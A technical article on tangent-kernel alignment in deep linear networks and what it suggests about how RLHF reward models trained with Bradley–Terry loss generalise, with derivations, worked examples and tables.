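# Kernel alignment in deep linear networks and what it implies for how reward models generalise

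## Reward models, tangent kernels and kernel alignment

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and gives the response a single score. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, so that the ones people preferred score higher. They then use the scores to pick among a language model's outputs, or to train the language model further by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare only a tiny share of the responses that a reward model will later score, so its usefulness depends on how it scores responses unlike those in its training data.

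The tangent kernel is a table of numbers recording which inputs a neural network treats as similar while it learns. In many networks, the table changes during training so that inputs with similar target values become more similar, a change called kernel alignment. Theorists can solve it almost exactly in deep linear networks, which stack several weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them.

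### How a reward model is built

A reward model is usually built from a pretrained language model, as Lambert (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The language model takes the prompt x followed by the response y and produces a vector, the hidden state, at every token (a word or piece of a word). Developers add a linear head, a single weight vector w, and compute the score as the inner product r(x, y) = w · h(x, y), where h(x, y) is the final layer's hidden state at the last token. Training can adjust only the head or both the head and the language model.

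The training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons. It assigns each item i a positive strength pᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). With pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), that probability becomes σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice people actually made:

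loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Because the loss never reaches zero, gradient descent keeps widening the gap between the scores even after the preferred response scores higher.

The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Zhao (2026) states a consequence of this as a proposition in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Adding any quantity c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged, because c(x) cancels in the difference. We therefore can't tell which response is better by comparing a score of 7 on one prompt with a score of 3 on another. With a linear head, the score difference is w · (h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)). The vector in brackets is the pair difference, the features of one response minus the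 features of the other. Fitting the head amounts to logistic regression on pair differences, in which any feature with the same value for both responses cancels.

A comparison also does not show which of the remaining features mattered. In one of Zhao's examples, a rater prefers a cautious medical answer to a shorter one that omits an important caveat. The label does not record how much the rater cared about caution and how much about brevity. The reward model has to infer this from many such pairs, usually in a single epoch (one pass through the data), which Lambert reports is how most practitioners train to avoid overfitting.

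### Three meanings of generalisation

When people ask whether a reward model generalises, they may have any of three quantities in mind.

Accuracy on new pairs from the same source is the easiest to measure. Developers hold back part of the comparison data and count how often the preferred response gets the higher score.

Accuracy on pairs from another source is usually lower. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a set of graded human preferences. It ordered 79.3% of held-out HelpSteer3 pairs correctly, but only 73.5% of pairs from UltraFeedback, whose labels derive from GPT-4, and 61.0% from Anthropic Helpful, a set of binary human choices. Some of this drop comes from the test sets themselves, since the same base model reached only 77.3% on UltraFeedback and 72.6% on Anthropic Helpful when trained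 directly on each. Training on HelpSteer3 instead therefore lowered accuracy by about 4 points on UltraFeedback and 12 on Anthropic Helpful. The datasets differ in prompts, response styles and labelling rules, so we can't tell from these figures which difference lowered accuracy.

The third quantity is the true value of the outputs that the score selects. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n responses, and selection keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the language model under training) shifts towards responses with high scores. Pairwise accuracy can be a misleading guide to the value of the outputs in both cases. Suppose a reward model ranks 16 responses perfectly, except that it puts the worst one first. It orders 105 of the 120 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 87.5%, but best-of-16 selection returns the worst response.

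In practice, a reward model's benchmark score predicts its performance better in best-of-n sampling than in reinforcement learning. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested 113 reward models on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark where most items require picking the one correct response out of four. They also had each reward model choose among 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics and coding. Average scores on the benchmark and on these tasks had a correlation of 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced weak policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy.

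A more accurate reward model can even train a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied language models that compare two stories by writing out a verdict instead of using a scalar head. Judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs at every model size, but judges that answered immediately trained the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge also had different training objectives, and the ratings came from a learned evaluator rather than people, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of reasoning. It does show that accuracy on fixed pairs does not always determine the quality of the resulting policy.

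### The tangent kernel

Consider a network with parameters θ and a single output f(x). A gradient step on one training example moves θ, and this changes the output at every other input too. The size of the change at x depends on how far the gradients at the two inputs overlap:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to θ. This is the tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018); the literature abbreviates it to NTK.

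Two steps lead from the definition to the network's predictions. Under gradient descent with very small steps and learning rate η, the parameters move as dθ/dt = −η Σᵥ ℓ′ᵥ ∇f(xᵥ). The sum runs over the training examples v, and ℓ′ᵥ is the derivative of the loss on example v with respect to the output there. By the chain rule, the output at x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first expression into the second gives the equation from which Shan and Bordelon (2021) start in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*:

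df(x)/dt = −η Σᵥ K(x, xᵥ) ℓ′ᵥ

The kernel matters for generalisation because the equation also holds for inputs outside the training set. Training changes the prediction on a new input only through that input's kernel values with the training examples. The simplest case is a reward model with a frozen language model, where only the linear head's weights w are trained. The gradient of the score with respect to w is the hidden state, so the kernel is the inner product of two hidden states. Training on one response therefore does not change the score of another if their hidden states are orthogonal.

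For the squared loss, the equation becomes de/dt = −ηKe, where e is the vector of errors on the training set and K is the matrix of kernel values between training inputs. If K stays constant, the part of the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue λ shrinks as exp(−ηλt), so the network fits directions with large eigenvalues first. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss follows the same general equation, but the derivative of this loss is not proportional to the error, so the exponential formula no longer holds.

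The eigenvalues depend on the inputs as well as the network. For a linear model f(x) = w · x, the kernel matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the matrix that records how much the inputs vary in each direction. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) illustrates this by fitting Legendre polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree. On evenly spread data, the eigenvalue for degree n is proportional to 2/(2n + 1), so the constant term's eigenvalue is 21 times that of degree ten. Gradient descent therefore favours low degrees whatever the target.

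Anisotropic data vary more in some directions than in others. Whitening rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, and a linear model on whitened data starts with no bias towards any direction. Whether the data are whitened matters when a feature predicts the training preferences but isn't what people value, as is sometimes true of response length. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) connects such shortcut features with the directions of largest kernel eigenvalue. A network may learn a shortcut feature early simply because it varies a lot.

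### Lazy and rich regimes

In the plain linear model, K never changes because the gradient with respect to w is x, which doesn't depend on the weights. With a second layer, the gradient for each layer contains the other layer's weights, so K changes as the weights change.

How much the kernel changes during training separates two regimes. In the lazy regime it hardly changes, so the network acts as a fixed-kernel method. Lavie and colleagues describe the limiting case. As the layers of a randomly initialised network become infinitely wide under the standard scaling, the parameters barely move and the internal representations stay fixed. A large multiplier on the output has a similar effect. Zhao shows that multiplying the output by a factor α makes the errors shrink at a rate proportional to α², while the total movement of the parameters stays below a bound proportional to 1/α, provided that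 the output starts near zero and the kernel's eigenvalues stay within fixed limits. With a large α, the predictions therefore reach their targets before the features change much.

In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the kernel and the internal representations change substantially. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) contrasts a kernel model, which fits weights on top of a fixed feature map (the function that turns an input into features), with a deep network, which also adapts the map to the data. Width alone does not decide the regime, since even infinitely wide networks learn features under some scalings of the weights and learning rate.

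In a small experiment, Shan and Bordelon trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units to tell odd from even handwritten digits, and compared it with a method that used the network's initial kernel throughout. The network's loss fell faster. Its kernel had also grown in overall size, which by itself speeds up learning, so they scaled up the initial kernel to match the final size. The network's loss still fell faster, because the structure of its kernel had also changed in a way that helped learning.

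Infinite-width results on lazy training assume random initial weights, but a reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so these results do not establish whether it trains in the lazy regime.

### Measuring alignment

To say how far a kernel has turned towards a target, Shan and Bordelon use the measure

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖_F ‖y‖²)

where y is the vector of target values on the training set and ‖K‖_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The matrix yyᵀ, whose entry for two examples is the product of their targets, would be the ideal kernel for this target. A is the cosine of the angle between K and yyᵀ when one reads both matrices as long vectors. It lies between 0 and 1 for any tangent kernel, and it reaches 1 only when K is a multiple of yyᵀ. Multiplying K by a constant leaves it unchanged. *Learning Kernels by Alignment for Multiclass Bayes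 Classification* (2026) gives the same formula for classification with labels of +1 and −1, where ‖y‖² is just the number of examples.

Let y = (1, 1, −1, −1) for four examples, so ‖y‖² = 4. If the kernel K is the identity matrix, each example is similar only to itself. Then yᵀKy = 4 and ‖K‖_F = √4 = 2, so the alignment is A = 4 / (2 × 4) = 0.5.

Adding a spike along y gives K = I + yyᵀ. The diagonal entries are now 2, and the off-diagonal entries are 1 for pairs of examples with the same label and −1 for pairs with opposite labels. The numerator is 4 + 16 = 20. The squared entries sum to 4 × 4 + 12 × 1 = 28, so ‖K‖_F = 5.29 and A = 20 / (5.29 × 4) = 0.94. A spike of the same size along v = (1, −1, 1, −1), which is orthogonal to y, lowers A instead.

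| Kernel | yᵀKy | ‖K‖_F | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| I + ¼yyᵀ | 8 | 2.65 | 0.76 |
| I + yyᵀ | 20 | 5.29 | 0.94 |
| I + vvᵀ | 4 | 5.29 | 0.19 |

The spike along y also speeds up learning. If the network's outputs start at zero, the initial error lies entirely along y, where the eigenvalue has risen from 1 to 5. Under the squared loss, the error then shrinks five times as fast if the kernel stays fixed at that value. Shan and Bordelon derive a kernel of this form, K₀ + γyyᵀ, where K₀ is the initial kernel and γ sets how fast the features change. They use a toy model whose features change so as to reduce the loss as quickly as possible. The model shows why alignment would be useful, but not whether gradient descent produces it in a real network.

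Whether a reported value of A is high depends on the number of examples, n. For the identity kernel with labels of ±1, A equals 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four examples and 0.03 for a thousand. A value of 0.2 may therefore be unremarkable on a handful of examples but high on a large set.

### Two separate questions

Alignment may explain why learned representations concentrate on features that predict the target. This link can be checked directly in a deep linear network, where the same equations govern the kernel and the weights. It is harder to check in other networks because the tangent kernel consists of gradients, which depend on both the hidden activations and the weights above them, so a rise in A does not show by itself that the representation changed. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), a study of networks whose test accuracy improves long after they have fitted the training data, found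 that A rose steadily in some runs but changed non-monotonically in others. An explanation of representation learning based on alignment has to account for both patterns.

We cannot tell from that concentration alone, whatever its cause, how a reward model will generalise, because the vector y holds only the recorded labels. A preference counts equally towards A whether the response won because it was correct or because it was long. In the three helpfulness datasets that Le and colleagues used, the preferred response was the longer one in 56% to 59% of pairs; in their three harmlessness datasets, it was the longer one in only 34% to 43%. A representation that concentrated on length could therefore gain accuracy on new pairs from one source and lose it on pairs from another. The value of selected outputs is also hard to predict, because selection favours extreme scores, and a feature that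 predicted preferences over the range people compared may stop doing so beyond it.

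## Why the kernel aligns with the target in a deep linear network

A deep linear network with L weight matrices and a single output computes

f(x) = w_Lᵀ W_(L−1) ⋯ W₂ W₁ x

where the last weight matrix is just a row, w_Lᵀ. Multiplying the matrices together gives a single vector of weights on the input, so the network can compute nothing that a plain linear model can't. Training is different, because the gradient for each layer contains the weights of all the others. Shan and Bordelon used this to derive the final kernel, and Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, also worked out when the alignment happens.

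Both derivations assume a linear target, y = sβ · x, where the unit vector β is the target's direction and s is its strength. They also assume gradient descent with very small steps and small random initial weights of size σ. If the training inputs don't span the whole input space, β stands for the part of the target direction that lies in their span.

### Why every layer becomes nearly rank one

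The argument starts from a quantity that training leaves unchanged. Let g = −Σᵥ ℓ′ᵥ xᵥ, the sum of the training inputs, each weighted by how strongly the loss pushes its output upwards. For layer k, let bₖ be the vector g after it has passed through the layers below, and let pₖ be the output weights carried back down through the layers above. The gradient step for the layer is then an outer product of the two:

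dWₖ/dt = η pₖ bₖᵀ

Passing bₖ through layer k gives bₖ₊₁, and carrying pₖ₊₁ back through layer k + 1 gives pₖ. So (dWₖ/dt)Wₖᵀ and Wₖ₊₁ᵀ(dWₖ₊₁/dt) are the same matrix, η pₖ bₖ₊₁ᵀ. Adding each to its own transpose gives the conservation law:

d/dt ( Wₖ Wₖᵀ − Wₖ₊₁ᵀ Wₖ₊₁ ) = 0

The loss enters only through g, which cancels, so the law holds for the Bradley–Terry loss as well as the squared loss.

With one weight per layer, f(x) = awx, and the law implies that a² − w² never changes. If a starts at 0.01 and w at 0.02, w² always exceeds a² by 0.0003. When a reaches 1, w is about 1.00015, so the two weights are almost equal even though w started at twice a.

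The same thing happens to whole matrices. Small initial weights make the conserved difference about σ², which is negligible once the weights have grown, so Wₖ Wₖᵀ ≈ Wₖ₊₁ᵀ Wₖ₊₁ for every pair of neighbours. Now start at the top. The last layer is a single row, so the matrix w_L w_Lᵀ has rank one. The layer below must match it, which forces W_(L−1) to have rank one too, with a single singular value u equal to the length of w_L. That layer in turn forces the next one down, and so on to the input. Every layer ends up in the form

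Wₖ ≈ u rₖ₊₁ rₖᵀ

where the r's are unit vectors and neighbouring layers share one. The initial matrices are random and nowhere near rank one, so this form becomes accurate only when the growing part of the weights is much larger than the part left over from initialisation.

### The kernel that results

The tangent kernel is a sum over layers. The gradient of f(x) with respect to Wₖ is the outer product of pₖ with the activations that enter layer k. Layer k therefore contributes |pₖ|² times the inner product of those activations for the two inputs.

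In the first layer the activations are the raw inputs, and L − 1 matrices lie above it, each multiplying lengths by u. Its contribution is u^(2L−2) x · x′. In every other layer, the activations have already passed through W₁, which keeps only the component of the input along r₁. Write r for r₁. Counting the factors of u above and below gives u^(2L−2) (r · x)(r · x′) for each of these L − 1 layers, and the total is

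K(x, x′) = u^(2L−2) xᵀ [ (L − 1) r rᵀ + I ] x′

(Shan and Bordelon use L for the number of hidden layers, so their formula has L where this one has L − 1. An equation in the appendix of Atanasov and colleagues attaches the factor L − 1 to I instead, but adding up the layers confirms the version above, which is also the one in their main text.)

At the end of training, r has to be β. The network's output is u^L r · x, which can equal sβ · x only if r = β and u^L = s. On the training set, where y = sXᵀβ and X has the inputs as its columns, the final kernel matrix is then proportional to

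XᵀX + ((L − 1)/s²) yyᵀ

Shan and Bordelon obtained the same form, K₀ + γyyᵀ, from their toy model. Here it follows from ordinary gradient descent, with depth in place of the feature-learning rate γ.

After layer k the activations are u^k rₖ₊₁ (β · x), so two inputs with the same β · x have identical representations in every hidden layer. The tangent kernel can still distinguish them, because its I term comes entirely from the first layer's gradient, which contains the raw input. In a deep linear network started from small weights, the kernel aligns with the target and the representations concentrate on it, both because W₁ grows in only one input direction.

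### How alignment depends on depth

Suppose the data are whitened and span D dimensions. The matrix XᵀX then has D equal non-zero eigenvalues, and the target vector y is one of its eigenvectors. The spike multiplies the eigenvalue along y by L and leaves the other D − 1 alone. Putting these eigenvalues into the definition of A gives

A = L / √(L² + D − 1)

A wide network starts with a kernel close to x · x′ times a constant, for which A = 1/√D.

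| Weight matrices, L | Final A, D = 30 | Final A, D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| (at the start) | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.30 |

Atanasov and colleagues found the same steady rise with depth in simulations on 30-dimensional synthetic whitened data, with values approaching 1 for very deep networks.

In every row of this table after the first, the top eigenvector of the kernel matrix is exactly y and the hidden layers encode only β · x, even where A is low. With two layers and 1,000 dimensions, A is low because the other 999 eigenvalues, each half the size of the top one, dominate the Frobenius norm. A linear network would need about 65 layers to reach A = 0.9 in 1,000 dimensions. Differences in A between networks of different depths, or between datasets with different numbers of dimensions, are therefore weak evidence of which has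 learned better features.

### Two phases in a two-layer network

The final kernel does not reveal when the alignment happened. For two layers, Atanasov and colleagues could follow the whole course of training. Write the network as f(x) = aᵀWx, take whitened data and a learning rate of 1, and let b = Wβ be the hidden layer's response to the target direction. At first the outputs are close to zero, so the errors are almost equal to the targets, and the equations of training reduce to

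da/dt = s b,  db/dt = s a

The sum a + b grows as exp(st) and the difference a − b shrinks as exp(−st), so a and b approach a common vector, which grows by a factor of e in every interval of length 1/s. The response of W to directions orthogonal to β stays at its initial size. After a few such intervals, the growing part is much larger than the rest, and the kernel has its final shape. The time this takes does not depend on σ. Because the equations are linear, halving all the initial weights halves the weights at every later time and leaves their proportions unchanged.

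Fitting the data takes longer. The output is the product of two layers and starts at around σ², so it has to grow by a large factor before the loss falls noticeably. Once the layers have aligned, the squared weight size u² follows the logistic equation d(u²)/dt = 2u²(s − u²). Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the fitting phase begins at a time of about (1/s) log(s/σ²), but this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In their solution of the logistic equation, u² is already halfway to its final value at about half that time. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, derive the same factor of one half in a different way.

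The next table shows the solution for s = 1 and σ = 0.01, with 30 inputs and 30 hidden units. The calculation replaces products of the random initial weights with their averages.

| Time | Eigenvalue along β relative to the others | A | Loss relative to its initial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.28 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 1.99 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
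| 4 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

At time 2, the kernel has completed more than 90% of its alignment, while the loss has fallen by only half a per cent. Atanasov and colleagues named this silent alignment. With σ = 0.0001, the eigenvalue and A columns would be the same, but the output would reach half its final size at about time 9.6 instead of 5.

### Why the phases are closer together in deeper networks

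With three or more layers, the early growth is no longer exponential. Under the rank-one form, the weight size obeys

du/dt = u^(L−1) (s − u^L)

For L = 2 the initial growth rate relative to u is s, whatever the size of u. For L = 3 it is su, so small weights grow slowly at first and then very suddenly. The time to fit the data is about 1/((L − 2) s u₀^(L−2)), where u₀ is the initial weight size. With s = 1 and u₀ = 0.01, this is 100 for three layers and 5,000 for four. (Atanasov and colleagues give a figure L times larger, because a factor of L is missing from an intermediate step, but the dependence on the initial weights is the same.)

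Alignment slows down by the same power of σ. The first layer's gradient contains the product of the L − 1 layers above it, which is about σ^(L−1). Relative to the layer's own size σ, the rate of change is about σ^(L−2). Making the initial weights a hundred times smaller therefore multiplies both times by about 100 in a three-layer network. In a two-layer network, it lengthens the fitting time but not the alignment time. As the initial weights shrink, the ratio of fitting time to alignment time can therefore grow without limit for L = 2 but not for L ≥ 3.

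Alignment can still be silent in a deeper network because growth is so sudden. With L = 3, s = 1 and u₀ = 0.01 again, u has only doubled by time 50, halfway to fitting. By time 90 it has reached 0.1, so the squared growing part is already 100 times the squared initial weights, yet the output, u³, is only a thousandth of the target. This calculation assumes the rank-one form from the beginning, which real random weights don't satisfy. Atanasov and colleagues simulated three-layer networks with random initial weights, 30 inputs and 50 hidden units. They found that the time for the first layer to become half aligned and the time for the loss to halve both scaled as 1/σ. Alignment came first, though they have no proof that it must.

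### Anisotropic data: first Σβ, then β

So far we have assumed whitened data. For general data, let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the training inputs. While the outputs are near zero, every change to the first layer is an outer product with Σβ instead of β, so the early kernel has the same form as before but its spike points along Σβ.

Up to the factor s, Σβ is the average of yx. Each of its entries is the covariance between one input feature and the target, assuming the features average to zero. It differs from β in two ways:

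- It favours features that vary a lot. Suppose the target depends equally on two uncorrelated features with variances 9 and 1. The early spike then points along (9, 1), about 39 degrees from β.
- It includes features that the target doesn't use. Suppose the target depends only on a first feature with variance 1, and a second feature has a covariance of 0.8 with the first. The early spike points along (1, 0.8), also about 39 degrees from β, although the second feature's true weight is zero.

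This direction changes as the outputs grow, because the error that drives the first layer becomes Σ(sβ − v), where v is the vector of weights that the whole network currently applies to the input. With two uncorrelated features, the network soon accounts for the high-variance feature, and the remaining error comes mostly from the other one. The first layer then grows in that second direction until r reaches β. The final kernel therefore has its spike along β for any Σ, but this second turn happens while the loss is falling, so alignment is no longer silent and A can keep changing late in training. This is one possible explanation for the non-monotonic curves in *Two Speeds of Learning*, although that study did not use the networks this theory describes.

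Two papers from October 2026 suggest that the early direction holds under weaker assumptions than the original derivation used. Martin and colleagues assume whitened data for their exact results, but remark that the terms containing Σ drop out of the equations when the weights are small, so early alignment should occur without whitening. The alignment is with the average of yxᵀ, which for a single linear target is s(Σβ)ᵀ. The two accounts therefore agree, and whitening matters only because it makes Σβ and β point in the same direction.

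*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* drops the assumption of small weights. It studies extremely wide networks whose hidden activations have ordinary size and only the output starts near zero, and it solves for a single gradient step. For n training examples, let K_x be the matrix of inner products between inputs, divided by the input dimension. Before the step, the inner products of activations in each hidden layer are equal to K_x. After it, those in layer ℓ are

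K_x + (η² d_ℓ / n²) K_x y yᵀ K_x,  with d_ℓ = 1² + 2² + ⋯ + ℓ²

The added term is a spike along K_x y, which corresponds to Σβ in input space when the targets contain no noise. This result concerns the representation itself rather than the tangent kernel. Within a single network, the coefficient d_ℓ increases sharply with depth, from 1 in the first hidden layer to 5 in the second and 385 in the tenth. Simulations with ten hidden layers, 30 input dimensions and ten examples approached the formula as the width increased.

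The spike differs from what the small-weight theory predicts in two ways. It adds to the original similarities instead of replacing them, so after one step the hidden layers still represent everything they did before. It can also be tiny. If the number of examples grows in proportion to the input dimension D, the spike remains noticeable only when η²ℓ³ is at least comparable to D, which requires a very large step or a very deep layer.

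### The silent alignment theorem

Atanasov and colleagues also proved what a network learns if its kernel does align silently. The theorem applies to any network trained with the squared loss, linear or not, whose kernel behaves as follows:

1. Up to some time τ, the kernel may change shape freely but stays small, of size ε.
2. After τ, the kernel changes only in overall scale, growing towards a fixed kernel K∞.
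3. The product ετ goes to zero as the initial weights shrink.

The learned function is then

f(x) = f₀(x) + k∞(x) · K∞⁻¹ y

up to an error of order ετ. Here f₀ is the initial output, which is negligible for small initial weights, and k∞(x) lists the final kernel's values between x and each training input. The second term is kernel regression: a weighted sum of kernel values that fits all the training targets. In other words, the network ends up with the same function as a fixed-kernel method that had used the final kernel from the start.

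The proof treats the two periods separately. Before τ, the errors shrink at a rate of at most about ε, so they change by no more than about ετ and are still close to y when the kernel stops changing shape. After τ, each component of the error along an eigenvector of K∞ decays independently. The kernel's growing scale only changes how fast these components decay. Adding up the changes in the output over the rest of training gives the factor K∞⁻¹.

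For a linear network with L layers on whitened data, ε is about σ^(2L−2) and τ grows no faster than σ^(2−L), so the error is of order σ^L. The third condition therefore holds even for deep networks, where the two times are not strongly separated. On anisotropic data the second condition fails, because the kernel turns from Σβ to β while the loss is falling. A linear network still ends at the kernel regression solution for its final kernel, but only because every kernel it passes through would lead to the same function.

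The theorem assumes alignment. The rank-one argument is the reason to expect it in a linear network. For a nonlinear network, one would have to check the three conditions separately.

### Targets with more than one direction

A single linear target gives the network only one direction to learn. If there are several outputs, each with its own target, the network has to learn several directions of different strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, and each has its own alignment and fitting times. In a two-layer network, alignment is silent overall only if the weakest direction has aligned before the network starts to fit the strongest. Atanasov and colleagues write the condition as

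1/s_min ≪ (1/s_max) log(s_max/u₀²)

With u₀² = 10⁻⁸ and strengths between 0.5 and 2, the left side is 2 and the right side is 9.6, so the condition roughly holds. If the weakest strength is 0.1, the left side is 10, and the network starts to fit the strongest direction before the weakest has aligned.

Martin and colleagues analyse the case where the number of directions grows in proportion to the size of the network. They use whitened data and initialise one layer to zero and the other to a small random matrix with orthogonal columns. In the limit of small initial weights, all the directions begin to align within a fixed time, during which the loss does not change. The network then fits them one by one, strongest first, reaching a direction of strength sᵢ at about time log(1/ρ)/(2sᵢ), where ρ sets the size of the squared initial weights. For ρ = 10⁻⁸, it fits a direction of strength 2 at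 time 4.6 and one of strength 0.5 at time 18.4.

Their results also show that the speed of alignment depends on the width of the hidden layer. The distance between the learned and true directions shrinks exponentially if the layer is wide enough to hold all the target's directions, but only as 1/√t if it is too narrow. A network that is too narrow has to keep the strongest directions and drop the others, which takes a long time because those just above and just below the cut-off grow at almost the same rate. A network with a single output, such as a reward model, has only one direction to learn, so it avoids this slow case.

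Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, ask a related question about concepts. Suppose inputs vary in shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). A network represents shape as a consistent linear direction if the vector from circles to squares is the same for red inputs as for blue ones. Yang et al. measure this consistency by the cosine α between the two vectors. When α is high, a linear classifier trained to recognise shape on red inputs also works on blue ones. In their approximation, if blue circles and blue squares are four standard deviations apart, the classifier mislabels about 2% of blue inputs when α = 1 and 16% when α = 0.5.

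Their model is a two-layer linear network in which the output layer is always at its optimum for the current hidden layer, as if it learned infinitely faster. They also assume that the data treat the two values of each concept symmetrically. Let ν be the strength of the interaction between shape and colour divided by the strength of shape itself, with ν_x measured in the inputs and ν_y in the targets. At the end of training,

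α = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

If the targets contain no interaction, ν_y = 0 and α = 1 for any inputs. This agrees with the rank-one result, since directions absent from the target disappear from the representation. But if ν_x and ν_y are both 0.5, α is only 0.33. The representation weights each direction by the square root of its strength in the inputs times its strength in the targets, so a direction that matters slightly for the target can still take up much of the representation if the inputs vary a lot along it.

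α need not approach its final value steadily. When shape is the stronger signal, the network learns it first and α rises. The error that drives further learning of shape then shrinks, the network learns more of the interaction, and α falls to its final value. Yang and colleagues find that the initial weight scale controls how high α rises during training, so a network stopped part-way can represent shape more consistently than the same network trained to the end.

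## What alignment changes in a linear network and what it leaves the same

In a linear network with a single output and small initial weights, aligning the kernel with the target doesn't improve predictions on new inputs. Atanasov and colleagues proved that kernel regression gives the same function with any kernel from the course of training, and a plain linear model learns that function too. Alignment does change how fast the network fits its training data, what its hidden layers retain, and how easily it learns a second task.

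### Why every kernel gives the same function

With fewer training examples than input dimensions, many linear functions fit the training targets exactly. Kernel regression picks the one with the smallest norm, and the kernel defines the norm. Up to overall scale, the kernels in a deep linear network have the form

K(x, x′) = xᵀ(I + Aββᵀ)x′

From here to the end of the section, A is the strength of the spike, not the alignment measure. In a wide network it rises from about 0 to L − 1. The squared norm of a function f(x) = w · x is wᵀ(I + Aββᵀ)⁻¹w, which works out as

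|w|² − (A / (1 + A)) (β · w)²

This norm gives a discount to functions that point along β, so a larger A might seem to favour them. But all the functions that fit the data get the same discount. Let sβ be the shortest weight vector that fits. Any other is w = sβ + v, where v is orthogonal to every training input. Since β is a combination of training inputs, v is orthogonal to β as well, and the squared norm becomes

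s² / (1 + A) + |v|²

The first term is the same for every candidate, so v = 0 gives the minimum for any finite A.

Suppose the only training example is x = (1, 1), with target 2. The weight vectors (1, 1) and (2, 0) both fit it. Their squared norms are 2 and 4 without a spike, and 0.2 and 2.2 with a spike of strength A = 9 along (1, 1), so (1, 1) has the smaller norm in both cases. A spike of the same strength along (1, 0) would change the minimum-norm solution to about (1.82, 0.18). Gradient descent from small weights can't produce that spike, because every update to the first layer is a combination of training inputs, and (1, 0) is not a multiple of (1, 1).

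Atanasov and colleagues write the proof for a spike along β, but it works for any spike direction that is a combination of training inputs, so it also covers anisotropic data, where the early spike points along Σβ. The proof does not cover the first moments of training in a narrow network, because the network's random initial kernel may not have this form.

The vector β in the proof is the direction of the function that fits the training data, which may differ from the true target direction. With 50 examples of isotropic data (data that vary equally in every direction) in 100 dimensions, the smallest-norm function that fits the examples captures only the part of the target in the 50 dimensions they span. On average, its squared error on new inputs is half the target's variance. A ten-layer network, with A = 9 at the end of training, makes the same error as a one-layer model. If the labels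 contain noise, the fitted function includes it, and the kernel aligns with the noise too.

Shan and Bordelon measured alignment only on training inputs and left open how it affects generalisation. The proof answers that question for this kind of linear network, provided that training uses the squared loss, runs to convergence and has no ridge penalty (a penalty on large weights). In nonlinear networks, the initial and final kernels can give quite different functions, so alignment may affect generalisation.

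### Faster fitting

The toy model in which Shan and Bordelon first derived the kernel K₀ + γyyᵀ shows how alignment speeds up training. Let the matrix Ψ hold one feature vector for each training example, so that K = ΨᵀΨ, and let e be the vector of errors. One gradient step on the predictions turns e into (I − ηK)e. The features take a gradient step of their own, at a relative rate γ, to reduce the squared length of that next error. For very small steps,

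de/dt = −ηKe,  dΨ/dt = γηΨeeᵀ

The sum K + γeeᵀ then stays constant, because the changes in its two terms cancel. If the outputs start at zero, eeᵀ starts at yyᵀ, so at every later time

K = K₀ + γ(yyᵀ − eeᵀ)

Once the error has vanished, this is K₀ + γyyᵀ.

With K₀ = I, γ = 1, η = 1 and four examples with labels of ±1, the eigenvalue along y rises from 1 to 5 during training. The loss halves by time 0.18, compared with 0.35 for a fixed kernel, and falls to 1% of its initial value by time 0.62 instead of 2.30. The speedup grows during training because the eigenvalue rises only as the error shrinks. The eigenvalue is halfway through its rise when half the loss remains, so alignment in this model is not silent.

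Shan and Bordelon compared the model with a wide residual network trained on 100 images. They divided the network's output by γ and multiplied the learning rate by γ². With this scaling, the loss initially falls at the same rate for any γ, but the features change at a rate proportional to γ. With a larger γ, the kernel aligned sooner and further, and the training loss fell faster.

In a deep linear network, the small initial weights that produce clean alignment also cause the long wait before the loss starts to fall.

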